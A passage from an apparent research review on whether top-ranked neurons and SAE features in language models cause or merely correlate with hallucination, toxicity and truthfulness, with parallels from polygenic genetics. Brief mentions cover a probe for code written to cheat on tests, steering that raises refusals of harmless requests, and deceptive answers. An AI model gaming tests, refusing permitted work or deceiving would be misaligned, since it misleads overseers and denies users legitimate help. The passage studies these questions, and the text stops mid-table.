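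Top-ranked units can pass a comparison with random units even when removing them makes hallucination worse. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* reports that ablating the 200 top-ranked SAE features had a far larger effect than ablating random features. But the ablation increased wrong answers about entities the model knew from 62% to 77%, and correct answers fell from 8% to zero.

Vaddi and Vaddi measured the hallucination rate directly and found that changing the H-neurons' activations had almost no effect on it. They tested three models on 200 held-out questions from each of the six domains. Setting the H-neurons to zero raised the rate by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316), or about seven answers in 3,600. Tripling their activations lowered it by 0.06 points, and intervening on random neurons changed it by almost nothing. Most of the tasks had fixed answer options, so this is stronger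 evidence about wrong choices than about invented facts in open-ended answers.

Vankadaru and colleagues also found no reliable benefit from steering hallucination-associated neurons on medical questions. Steering the selected neurons changed the output measure by 0.012, and steering random neurons changed it by 0.008. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.0002 to 0.0096, so a small advantage remains possible. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant benefit, but several had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers in the test set, too few to detect a modest effect.

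The team describes the steered neurons as those with the highest contribution scores, so this is not a clean test of ranking by AUROC. The team also measured activations at two token positions, and the neurons' AUROC ranks barely correlated between them (0.03 to 0.10), so a neuron that predicts hallucination well at one position may predict it poorly at another.

Redundancy could explain some of these null results, since other neurons may perform the same function as the suppressed ones. Cavus and colleagues propose intervening on neurons that are highly correlated with those the probe selected, but have not yet done so. If suppressing the correlated neurons had the same effect as suppressing the H-neurons, the H-neurons would have no special role. Suppressing both groups together would show whether either had been compensating for the loss of the other.

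## Do rankings by prediction and by causal effect agree within one model?

Even if every search had found the same hallucination neurons, that would not have shown that they cause hallucination. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) ranked the outputs of the weight matrices in Llama 3.1 8B by average activation. Rankings based on 8 texts and on 128 texts were almost identical, with a Spearman correlation of 0.994. But zeroing the lowest-ranked 30% of outputs, which should have been the safest to remove, raised perplexity to about 140,000. Doing the same with a slightly less stable ranking, based on integrated gradients, raised it only to 98.

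A more direct test is to rank the same units by prediction and by causal effect. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) did this in five models in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* Each model read a record giving a website's name and IP address, then had to repeat one of them. The units were single numbers in the output of an attention head. The predictive ranking measured how much a unit's activation revealed about whether the prompt was one of these retrieval tasks or ordinary arithmetic. The causal ranking measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell when the team zeroed the unit.

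The unit with the largest causal effect was usually a very good detector, but it ranked first on both measures in only one of the five models. Matching first places is a strict test, because when many units separate the prompts almost perfectly, small differences decide which comes first. The AUROC of the top causal unit is more informative. It was 0.97 or higher in four models, where random units from the same head averaged 0.68 to 0.75, but only 0.67 in the fifth, Qwen3-8B. The comparison covered only heads that the team had already chosen for their causal effect, so it doesn't show how many good detectors elsewhere in the model have no effect.

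The scores also depended heavily on the texts. When Kadir and colleagues tested the same five units on internet records from another source, mixed with trivia questions, the units' AUROCs ranged from 0.29 to 0.87, and three were below 0.5.

### The features behind a truth probe

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis et al., 2026) compared much longer lists. The team gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements, for example about cities or inventors, and told it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. A probe from earlier research separated the true statements from the false ones using layer 20 activations, with an AUROC of 0.98. The team wanted to know which of 16,384 SAE features the probe relied on, and whether the model relied on the same ones.

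The probe's score for a text is approximately a sum over features:

score ≈ Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

For the probe ranking, the team used the size of w · dᵢ, where w is the probe's direction and dᵢ is the output vector of feature i. This measures how closely the feature's output vector lines up with the probe. For the causal ranking, they used the size of the gradient of M with respect to fᵢ, where fᵢ is the feature's activation and M is the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False".

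The rankings by prediction and by causal effect mostly disagreed, although they agreed far more than chance would predict. Their top 100 features had 12 in common, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. Over all features, the Spearman correlation between the rankings was 0.10.

The team then ablated features. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both rankings changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on 27%. Removing 16 features that ranked high only in the probe ranking changed it on 6%, and removing random features changed it on 1%. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so the ablations had not simply broken it.

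The comparison favoured the shared features, because the team chose them partly for their estimated influence on the output. The gap was also smaller when the team ranked features on one half of the statements and ablated them on the other half. Ablating shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, and ablating probe-only features changed 8.5%.

A further comparison used 16 features per set and averaged over five runs:

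| Basis for choosing the features | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe, including activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Tiwari and colleagues found the most effective set of features without using any information about what affects the model's output. They trained a small set to reproduce the probe's score from the features' contributions, fᵢ (w · dᵢ). Deleting the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of answers, and removing only these 16 features changed almost as many. Only three of them were among the 16 features most aligned with the probe.

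The difference comes from including activation. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 adds only 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 10 adds 3. Ablating a feature that is hardly ever active changes almost nothing, however well its output vector lines up with the probe. The gradient ranking also leaves out activation. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by a difference in activation, so it would have been a fairer causal ranking.

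The study is weaker evidence against discrimination scores than its title suggests, because it did not rank features by their individual AUROCs. A discrimination score uses a unit's activation and ignores its output vector, while the alignment score uses the output vector and ignores the activation.

Tiwari and colleagues also argue that the shared features control the answer in a consistent direction, because removing 16 of them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". But the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements before the removal. If "True" and "False" answers had changed at the same rate, the split would have been about 80 to 10, so these counts are only slight evidence of a consistent direction.

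Removing more features gives better evidence. With 96 removed, the average margin in favour of "True" fell from 2.28 to 0.10, and 31% of answers changed. Removing another 30 raised the margin to 1.87 and reduced the share of changed answers to 10%. The extra features had been pushing the model towards "False". Neither ranking could show this because both were unsigned.

The main results cover one model, one layer and one SAE. The team also tried the method on a probe that detects code written to cheat on tests, but the SAE reconstruction kept only 26% of that probe's signal, so ablating features hardly changed its prediction. If an SAE leaves out most of what a probe responds to, ranking the SAE's features is of little use.

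### Neurons that separate a model's own decisions

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, tested a marginal score in models that process speech. They played recordings of older adults describing a picture of a kitchen, and asked the models whether each speaker was cognitively healthy or impaired. They scored neurons with ConAct, the culture study's measure of the difference in how often a neuron is active.

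They calculated the scores from 15 healthy and 15 impaired speakers whom the model had classified correctly and with some confidence. For each group, they selected the 0.5% of neurons with the largest difference in favour of that group, or 2,211 to 23,592 neurons depending on the model. They repeated the selection with speech alone and with different kinds of transcript, which gave 24 sets across five models. They then zeroed each set and compared the effect with that of zeroing 20 random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer.

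Seven of the 24 sets shifted the model's decisions significantly more than the random sets did, all in the expected direction. In Kimi-Audio, zeroing one set of "healthy" neurons reversed 88% of the model's correct decisions about healthy speakers, compared with 16% for random sets. These decisions were fairly easy to change, since the model's confidence was often low and its balanced accuracy was only 64%, but zeroing random sets changed far fewer of the same decisions.

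High-scoring neurons may have larger effects than random ones only because they are more active. Zhao and colleagues therefore added an activity-matched control for the eight neuron sets with the largest effects. For each set, they drew 20 comparison sets from the remaining neurons, matching the number of neurons in each layer, how often they were active and their average activation. They did not use speaker labels to choose the comparison sets.

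Zeroing these activity-matched neurons often moved the decision substantially, in either direction. For the Kimi-Audio set, zeroing the real neurons raised the log-odds of "impaired" by 1.60. Zeroing the activity-matched sets raised it by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.60. Six of the seven successful sets also passed this stricter test, though less decisively than the first test. For the seventh, zeroing the activity-matched neurons usually had a larger effect than zeroing the real ones, and in the opposite direction.

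The toxicity and hallucination experiments did not control for activity, but the speech study shows that activity does not always explain all of the advantage of high-scoring neurons.

However, 17 of the 24 sets failed the first test, and two of the five models had no successful set. Even the successful sets may contain many neurons that contribute nothing. When the team doubled the Kimi-Audio set by adding the next neurons in the ranking, the change in the average probability of "impaired" fell from 0.267 to 0.064. The added neurons mostly cancelled the effect of the higher-ranked ones, although their scores were only slightly lower.

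Predicting the diagnosis did not require the selected neurons. Probes trained on the selected sets had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.97, well above the 0.67 to 0.84 of the models' own answers, but probes on equally large random sets did almost as well, and a simple classifier based on the words in the transcript reached 0.91. The selected neurons had an advantage only in small sets. The top eight beat eight random neurons by 0.118 on average and the top 32 beat 32 random ones by 0.041, but the gap had largely closed by 128 to 512 neurons. None of these differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. The work on medical hallucinations showed much the same pattern.

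### Decision bias and discrimination

An ablation can change a model's decisions without changing how well its scores separate two groups. Suppose a model classifies speakers as impaired when their log-odds of impairment are above zero. It gives two healthy speakers log-odds of −1.0 and −0.5, and two impaired speakers log-odds of 0.4 and 1.2, so it classifies all four correctly. If an ablation adds 1.1 to all four values, the model classifies everyone as impaired. The AUROC is still 1, because the impaired speakers still have the highest values.

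Most of the effect in the speech models was a uniform shift in log-odds, which is a change in decision bias. For the four sets with the largest effects, adding one constant to every speaker's log-odds accounted for 61% to 91% of the mean squared change. The rankings of speakers before and after the ablation had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96. The AUROC fell by 0.06 for one set, by 0.04 for another and hardly at all for the other two.

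Zero ablation may explain much of this. In the 30 recordings used to select the Kimi-Audio neurons, the share of tokens on which they were active was 9.4 percentage points higher for healthy speakers than for impaired ones, but across all 297 recordings in that half of the study it was only 3.9 points higher. Part of this drop is probably the winner's curse, and part may come from including speakers about whom the model was unsure or wrong. Neurons with such a small difference are active for both groups, so zeroing them affects everyone. Mean ablation might have a much smaller effect.

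ConAct found neurons that strongly influence the decision, but most of their influence did not come from the difference between groups that ConAct measures. That could be acceptable for toxicity, where an engineer may be happy to make every continuation less toxic, but it would be a problem for refusals. Ablating some neurons might make a model refuse more harmful requests only by making it more likely to refuse any request, including harmless ones. Measuring refusals only on harmful requests would not reveal this.

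### Features that detect and features that steer

In the SAE study described in the first section, few features had both a high input score and a high output score. One that did, a layer-18 feature in Gemma 2 2B, responded to "contact", but amplifying it made the model write "lenses" repeatedly, as though "contact" had been the previous word. Arad and colleagues found that features with high input scores tended to promote words that often occur next to the word they detect, even when their output scores were also high.

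The output score is itself a causal measurement. In a separate test, the team amplified each feature on 50 prompts and counted how many of its 20 listed tokens appeared in each continuation. The average count rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4 when they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no difference. The output score and this count use the same list of tokens, so some improvement was almost guaranteed.

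The AxBench ratings given in the first section are a more independent test. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement there, but they are comparing their filtered features with the SAE scores published in the AxBench paper. Their unfiltered features already scored higher than those published scores, so the filter accounts for only part of the improvement.

Rankings based on activations can still be useful for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) tested four such rankings in two models. In Llama 2 7B, steering with the features ranked highest by difference in class means raised the success rate on a detoxification task from 62.8% to 80.8%. A probe direction trained on the same activations reached 71.4%.

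The order within these rankings was less reliable. As Liu and colleagues increased the number of features from 100 to 1,500, steering improved at first, then levelled off or got worse. They also made 32 mixed sets, each containing the top 50 features and another 50 drawn at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of these sets steered better than the top 100 features.

That result is weaker than it seems, because a few of the 32 mixed sets will do well by luck. Even if the top 100 steered better than the average mixed set by one standard deviation of the mixed sets' results, about five of the 32 would still beat the top 100.

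The method that Liu and colleagues propose provides stronger evidence that the top features are not the best choice. It replaces some of them with lower-ranked features whose output vectors resemble those of the top ones. This improved the success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking, though by only 1.4 percentage points on average. The team attributes this to SAEs often splitting one concept into several similar features. These can have similar effects on the output but very different scores, for instance because one is active on many more texts than another.

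In one self-driving system, prediction and effect agreed well. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), the researchers edited road images to turn a green light red or add a stop sign or a pedestrian. Among the SAE features that responded most to each edit, those whose activation rose also tended to increase braking when the researchers amplified them. The comparison left out features that responded weakly, so it does not show whether any of them also affect braking.

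### Do the label and the layer explain the difference?

The two rankings seem to agree better when the label is the model's own decision and the units are close to the output. One would expect this, because a label based on the model's decision cannot reflect something the model detects but doesn't act on, and a unit near the output has fewer later layers that could cancel its contribution or leave it unused.

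One result on whole directions fits the idea about labels. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model writes data as plain JSON, a common format, or wraps it in formatting marks. They found a single direction that predicted which the model would do, and adding that direction to the activations switched the model from one to the other.

In the truth-probe study, the two rankings mostly disagreed, which the label and the layer may partly explain. The label was whether a statement was true, but the model answered "True" 89% of the time and was right on only 40% of statements, so the label was a poor indicator of the model's decision. The layer was at about the midpoint of the network, far from the output. But including activation in the probe-based selection nearly tripled its effect with the same label and layer, so the choice of score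 mattered at least as much.

In the speech study, Zhao and colleagues selected neurons using only speakers whom the model had judged correctly, so the selection could not show whether the neurons followed the model's decision or the speaker's diagnosis. Speakers whom the model misjudged can separate the two. If the neurons follow the decision, those that respond to healthy speakers judged to be impaired should resemble the original "impaired" set. The team also selected neurons by diagnosis from recordings that the model had misjudged or was unsure about, and found very little overlap with the set for the opposite diagnosis. This suggests that the neurons did not simply follow the decision, although including the unsure cases may have hidden some overlap.

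The speech results also contradict the idea about layers. In the three models with successful sets, the selected neurons were relatively concentrated in early layers. Zeroing them only at the final token, where the model predicts its answer, had little effect. In the two models where the team could test other positions, zeroing them at the question and answer options that followed the recording had the largest effect.

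The input and output scores of Arad and colleagues disagreed in both early and late layers, so depth does not predict agreement between these scores either. However, the output score may miss early features that act through other units.

The clearest counterexample comes from *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, in which Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. The model divides each image into patches and keeps a vector, called a token, for each patch. It reads its final answer from an additional classification token. The model counted correctly on every training and test image, so its decision always matched the true count.

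The researchers trained probes to read the number of shapes in an image from single tokens, and patched tokens between images with different numbers of shapes. In the middle layers, probes could not read the count accurately from the tokens for the shapes. But copying such a token from an image with two shapes to the same position in an image with one changed the model's answer from one to two. In the final layers, patching these tokens had no effect, although probes read the count from them with over 90% accuracy.

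Probes could also read the count from the classification token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still adding information to the token in the middle layers, which would overwhelm the patch. By the final layers, attention may have stopped carrying information from the shape tokens to the classification token, in which case the shape tokens could no longer affect the output.

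These tests patched whole tokens, each with 768 numbers, so they do not rank single units. They do show that a good predictor can fail to be a cause even when its label is identical to the model's decision and it is in the final layers. Like the shape tokens, a late unit in a language model could predict the decision without causing it if no later attention head reads from that unit.

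## Is an unwanted behaviour carried by a few units or by many?

If thousands of units each contribute a little to a behaviour, the units at the top of a ranking might account for very little of it, even if every one of them is a cause. Geneticists call a trait with many small causes polygenic, and for several years they were puzzled by how little of such traits their lists of genetic variants explained.

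### A correct list that explains little

Suppose a model has 350,000 neurons and writes toxic continuations for 40% of prompts. Exactly 10,000 of the neurons produce this toxicity, each contributing equally and additively. A researcher finds 100 of them, with no false positives, and ablates them. Toxicity falls by a hundredth of its value, from 40% to 39.6%.

The list is excellent by one standard, because all 100 of its neurons are causes, while 100 random neurons would include only about three. But telling 39.6% from 40% takes about 120,000 continuations with the ablation and as many without it. With a few thousand prompts, the ablation would appear to do nothing, and the researcher might dismiss all 100 causes as correlates.

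Real causes are unlikely to be equal. The table keeps 10,000 causes and changes only how unequal they are.

| Sizes of the effects | Share produced by the top 100 | Causes needed for half the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1% | 5,000 |
| Exponential (many small, some moderately large) | 6% | about 1,900 |
| Inversely proportional to rank | 53% | 75 |

In the last row, the strongest cause is twice as strong as the second and three times as strong as the third. A short list of the strongest causes would then be very useful, even though the behaviour still has 10,000 causes.

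If 10,000 neurons contributed equally to a behaviour, a search for the top 100 would also be hard to repeat. Chance would decide which neurons ranked highest, and two searches on different texts would share one neuron on average. The searches for hallucination neurons overlapped far more than that, though only partly, and their disagreement doesn't prove that the neurons they selected are harmless.

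Small, independent causes cannot have high discrimination scores. If 10,000 equal, independent causes fully determined a behaviour, each would have a correlation of 0.01 with it. Under the earlier formula for bell-curve activations, that correlation gives an AUROC of 0.5045. The standard error with Suau and colleagues' 2,500 comments is 0.014, so noise would hide them all.

An AUROC of 0.85, on the other hand, requires a correlation of 0.74, which accounts for more than half the variance, so two independent units cannot both score that high. If 1,000 neurons all score 0.85, their average correlation with one another must be at least about 0.55. So if toxicity is polygenic, the highest-scoring neurons are probably those that track many causes at once, as unit C did, whether or not they contribute to toxicity themselves.

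### Thousands of variants for height

Geneticists once expected a complex trait to have only a few causal sites in the genome. *An expanded view of complex traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017) describes a 1999 study of autism that proposed 15 or more, a strikingly high number at the time. A 2014 study of height found 697 regions that passed the genome-wide threshold, but together they explained only 16% of the variation between people. Most of the remaining inherited variation came from common variants whose effects were too weak to pass the threshold.

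Boyle and colleagues estimated that 62% of common genetic variants are associated with height. Most of these only correlate with a causal variant nearby, but the team estimated that more than 100,000 affect height themselves. The median variant was associated with a height difference of 0.14 mm, compared with 1.43 mm for variants that passed the significance threshold. Even variants with p-values as high as 0.5 tended to have effects in the same direction in a second sample, so the weak associations were not just noise.

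Larger samples made the list much longer. Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, combined data from 5.4 million people and also reanalysed earlier, smaller studies:

| People | Variants found | Share of the genome close to one |
|---|---|---|
| 130,010 | 240 | 0.5% |
| 695,648 | 2,794 | 5.8% |
| 4,080,687 | 9,863 | 18.4% |
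| 5,314,291 | 12,111 | 21.6% |

The 12,111 variants predict 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, and around 10% to 20% in other groups. In Europeans, the regions around these variants contain nearly all of the heritability that common variants can explain. Regions around random variants, matched for frequency and linkage disequilibrium, contain about 27% of that heritability. Height therefore has very many causes, but they are concentrated in about a fifth of the genome. They are less spread out than Boyle and colleagues suggested when they concluded that most 100,000-letter stretches of DNA affect height.

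A correct list of the genomic regions that contribute to a trait can explain only a small part of it. *Omnigenic architecture of human complex traits* (Pritchard, 2018) reports that the 108 regions known at the time for schizophrenia accounted for about 10% of the explained variance.

Short lists were still informative about biology. Yengo and colleagues found that the same broad groups of genes stood out at every sample size, including the smallest. Variants with larger effects also tended to lie closer to genes that cause disorders of skeletal growth. Researchers might similarly learn from a list of top neurons what kind of computation a behaviour involves, even if ablating those neurons changes little.

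### Core and peripheral causes

Boyle and colleagues proposed the "omnigenic" model to explain why so many genes matter. It distinguishes a modest number of core genes, which affect a trait directly, from peripheral genes, which affect it only by altering the activity of core genes. Their examples of core genes include IRX3 and IRX5, the genes behind the FTO association with obesity. Genes in a cell regulate one another through a dense network, so any gene active in the relevant tissue is likely to be a few steps from a core gene. If peripheral genes outnumber core genes by 100 to 1, their small effects can add up to most of the total effect on the trait. *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance* (Liu, Li and Pritchard, 2019) later put the argument in a mathematical form in which most heritability comes from weak, indirect effects.

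Wray, Wijmenga and colleagues (2018), in *Common Disease Is More Complex*, accept that common diseases are polygenic but dispute that each has only a few core genes. They argue that biological systems have many backups, so there may be so many core genes that distinguishing them from other genes becomes meaningless. They also consider the word "omnigenic" unnecessary, since geneticists already had the "infinitesimal model", in which every site in the genome contributes. *Inherited and somatic components in the pathogenetics of common diseases* points out that there are still no objective criteria for deciding which genes are core.

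Wray and colleagues point out that a small association between a gene variant and a disease doesn't mean the gene is a weak target for treatment. A common variant may change a gene's activity only slightly, while a drug that blocks the gene's product can have a large effect. As noted earlier, zeroing a neuron whose activation hardly varies between texts can likewise change what the model writes.

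Transformers are even more densely connected than cells, because each unit writes to a residual stream that every later layer can read, so we should expect many weak, indirect effects. The distinction between core and peripheral is also easier to test in a model. Boyle and colleagues suggest that genes could be defined as core if, once the state of all of them is known, the peripheral genes make no further difference. A researcher could hold a proposed core set of neurons at their normal activations, ablate others, and see whether the behaviour changes. Passing this test is interesting only if the core set is small, because the whole residual stream after the last layer would pass trivially, since everything reaches the output through it.

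### How preference training lowers toxicity

The closest neural counterpart to the genetic studies concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training models to avoid unwanted output. Each training example is a prompt with two continuations, one preferred to the other. The training minimises

loss = −log σ(β(r₊ − r₋)), where r = log(new probability / original probability)

Here r₊ belongs to the preferred continuation and r₋ to the rejected one, σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred continuation gains probability relative to the rejected one.

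Andrew Lee and colleagues proposed in 2024 that DPO makes a model less toxic mainly by reducing the activations of a few "toxic neurons", whose output vectors promote toxic words. Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested this proposal in four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They trained a probe to recognise toxic comments from the last layer's activations, then selected the 256 neurons whose output vectors aligned most closely with the probe's direction. In the original model, they set these neurons to their average activations after DPO. If the proposal is right, this patch should reproduce most of DPO's effect.

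The models continued 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke very toxic text, and a classifier scored each continuation from 0 to 1. The last column is explained below.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
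| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

The patch reproduced less than a quarter of the effect in every model, so the toxic neurons cannot be the main explanation. But Lee and colleagues had reason to single them out. In GPT-2 Medium, the model used to revisit their claims, 256 neurons make up 0.26% of the total but account for about 90 times that share of the effect. The 59 neurons whose output vectors promote recognisably toxic words account for 19.7% of the effect. The evidence is much weaker in Gemma, where the drop of 0.006 equals about seven of the 1,199 continuations changing from certainly toxic to certainly harmless.

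Yang and colleagues chose the neurons by output direction, so these shares do not measure how well a list based on AUROC would perform. Selecting by output direction ignores activation, a weakness shared by the alignment ranking in the truth-probe study. In GPT-2 Medium, most of the 100 best-aligned neurons had slightly negative average activations both before and after DPO. A negative activation reverses the output vector, so these "toxic" neurons were already pushing slightly away from toxicity. Choosing neurons by activation times alignment might have produced a more effective set of 256.

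### The four groups

To account for the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues looked at every feed-forward neuron. A neuron's contribution to toxicity is its activation times the alignment of its output vector with the probe. DPO lowered this contribution in 52% to 58% of neurons and raised it in the others. The team sorted the neurons whose contribution fell into four groups, according to the signs of the alignment and of the original activation. The numbers here are invented:

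| Output vector | Activation before and after DPO | Contribution before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic (+1) | 0.50 → 0.45 | 0.50 → 0.45 |
| Toxic (+1) | −0.10 → −0.15 | −0.10 → −0.15 |
| Anti-toxic (−1) | 0.50 → 0.55 | −0.50 → −0.55 |
| Anti-toxic (−1) | −0.10 → −0.05 | 0.10 → 0.05 |

Each contribution falls by 0.05. DPO lowers activation in the two groups with toxic output vectors and raises it in the two with anti-toxic output vectors, which promotes non-toxic output. A search limited to active neurons with toxic output vectors would find only the first of these four groups. Patching that whole group reproduced 41% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, but only 2% to 7% in the other three models.

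Patching all four groups lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. Patching can beat DPO because it leaves out the neurons that DPO shifted in the wrong direction. However, the four groups contain more than half of the neurons, so this result reflects a widespread change and does not locate toxicity in particular neurons.

The team also selected the groups in a way that made success likely. Random changes to a model would lower the contribution of about half its neurons, and patching in only those changes would push the model away from toxicity. DPO's changes do look nearly random by one measure, since the correlation between a neuron's shift in activation and its alignment with the probe was at most 0.004. Patching the neurons whose contribution rose made every model more toxic, but that would also happen if the changes were random.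 A better control would apply random shifts of the same size, keep those that lower the contribution to toxicity, and compare the result with the four groups.

Using averages, as in mean ablation, could also cause part of the drop. Patching in the averages from before DPO would show how much. The effect may be small, since the patched models predicted ordinary text about as well as before.

In another experiment, the team did not use the trained model but changed the activations of 55% of neurons by 1%, lowering each neuron's contribution to toxicity. This reduced toxicity to 0.203 in GPT-2 Medium, 0.241 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral, as low as DPO or lower, with some loss of accuracy in continuing Wikipedia sentences. Choosing the least active neurons instead of the best-aligned ones also reduced toxicity, though less well in three of the models. Many tiny changes can therefore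 be enough to reduce toxicity, even when they avoid the most active neurons.

### Removing a behaviour and producing it

Even if training reduces toxicity through many neurons, the toxicity may not have many causes. Suppose that one neuron adds 10 to the logit of an insult and no other neuron affects it. Training then changes 10,000 other neurons so that each subtracts 0.001, which returns the logit to zero. Patching would correctly trace the reduction to those 10,000 neurons, but one neuron produced the whole behaviour, and ablating it would have reduced the logit by the same amount.

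DPO is likely to spread its changes across many neurons because Yang and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the original model, and many small changes can disturb ordinary text less than one large change. The neurons' output vectors barely changed direction during training (their cosine similarity before and after was 0.99, where 1 means the same direction), so the model kept nearly everything it could use to write toxic text.

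Ablating or damping neurons in the original model tests more directly what produces toxicity. AurA's results suggest that sets of thousands of neurons include some that cause toxicity, but they do not show how much those neurons' effects differ.

### About 100 neurons for a grammatical rule

Some behaviours depend on far fewer neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Their measure, M, is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the incorrect one.

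The team ranked neurons by attribution patching with a modified gradient, using 300 pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent". It then tested the top neurons, called a circuit, on 40 new pairs. One test keeps the circuit and replaces all other feed-forward neurons with their averages:

faithfulness = (M with only the circuit − M with all ablated) / (normal M − M with all ablated)

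The other test, completeness, uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and keeps everything else. If the normal margin is 5 and ablating all the neurons reduces it to 1, a circuit that preserves a margin of 4.8 has a faithfulness of 0.95. If ablating the circuit leaves a margin of 1.2, its completeness is 0.05. The ideal values are 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

About 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to control agreement, and about 200 gave nearly ideal values on both tests. The number of distinct neurons may be even smaller, because the team counted the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two. The completeness result makes it unlikely that backup neurons could take over.

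The ablation method and the choice of unit both affect the count. Mean ablation leaves the other neurons' average contributions in place, and the model might fail without them. When the team used the values in each block's output instead of neurons, the circuits were about 100 times larger for the same model and task. Suau and colleagues scored both kinds of unit together, so a count of their toxicity "neurons" cannot be compared with a count of neurons alone.

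Arora and colleagues also found a single neuron that strongly controlled the model's answers. They asked an instruction-tuned version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they used attribution to pick out 257 neurons, including a few that promote naming a capital. When they changed the activation of one of these few, in layer 23, the model's top answer became the state's name instead of its capital for most of the 50 questions. A behaviour can therefore involve hundreds of neurons and still depend heavily on one of them.

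### From grammar to toxicity and deception

Subject-verb agreement is an unusually favourable case for a short list of units, because the model chooses between two forms of one verb in a single step, and the sentences in each pair differ only in whether a word is singular or plural. Toxic text, by contrast, includes slurs, threats and sexual insults, and the model may produce them over many tokens.

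Suppose there are 50 kinds of toxic continuation, each produced by its own 200 neurons. Each kind then has a circuit as small as the one for grammar, but toxicity as a whole depends on 10,000 neurons. Ablating the 200 neurons for one kind would eliminate it, but if all kinds are equally common, overall toxicity would fall by only 2%. Toxicity would therefore look concentrated in an experiment on one kind of continuation and spread out in an experiment on a broad set of prompts.

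Wray and colleagues describe a similar pattern in disease. In their example, 100 sites in the genome contribute to a disease, and an average person carries 20 risk variants. Patients carry more than average, but nearly every patient has a different combination, so no single variant is responsible for much of the disease in the population.

Some evidence suggests that toxicity varies in this way inside a model. Yang and colleagues found three main directions among the output vectors of GPT-2 Medium's toxic neurons, corresponding to strong swear words, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of the model's neurons pushed towards at least one of these directions and away from another. Li and Subramani also found, when studying how models predict names, that units can matter a great deal on individual prompts, while those that recur across prompts appear unimportant.

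However, how simple a behaviour looks does not reliably indicate how many causes it has. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* reports that even blood urate level, a much simpler trait than height or schizophrenia, is hugely polygenic. Complex decisions can also depend on a fairly small share of a model's units. In one speech model, zeroing 0.5% of the neurons reversed most of the model's correct decisions about healthy speakers.

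The grammar circuit and toxicity results give little guidance about deception. A deceptive answer might depend on one intermediate step, as the answers about state capitals did, and a few units at that step could then control it. The closest measurement in the studies covered so far comes from the truth-probe experiment, where removing 96 features changed 31% of a model's answers. But that model had been instructed to answer incorrectly, and a model that deceives without being told to might rely on different units.

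## How can causal units be separated from their correlates?

To find which genetic variants cause a trait, geneticists first check that an association appears in new samples of people, then use statistics to narrow it down to a few variants, and finally alter DNA in cells or animals to see what changes. The statistical step matters less in language models, because anyone with a model's weights can alter its units directly and measure the effect on its behaviour.

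### A credible set for three variants

Replication guards against luck but not against correlation, since a harmless variant that lies close to a cause will replicate too. Conditional analysis is the simplest way to separate the two. Researchers check whether a variant is still associated with the trait once they have adjusted for another. If the variants have a correlation of r and small effects, the adjusted z-score of variant 2 is about

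(z₂ − r z₁) / √(1 − r²)

Suppose variants 1, 2 and 3 have z-scores of 6.0, 5.8 and 5.0, and variant 1 has a correlation of 0.97 with variant 2 and 0.85 with variant 3. Adjusting for variant 1 leaves the other two with z-scores of −0.1 and −0.2, so a single cause could explain all three associations. Adjusting for variant 3 leaves variant 1 with a z-score of 3.3, so variant 3 is probably not that cause. But adjusting for variant 2 leaves variant 1 with a z-score of only 1.5, which is too low to tell whether variant 1 or variant 2 is the cause.

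Fine-mapping turns this into probabilities. Assume that exactly one of the three variants affects the trait and that each is equally likely to be the one. The probability that it is variant j, given the data, is its posterior inclusion probability (PIP). In a large sample this is roughly

PIPⱼ = exp(zⱼ²/2) / Σₖ exp(zₖ²/2)

| Variant | z-score | exp(z²/2), relative to variant 1 | PIP |
|---|---|---|---|
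| 1 | 6.0 | 1 | 0.76 |
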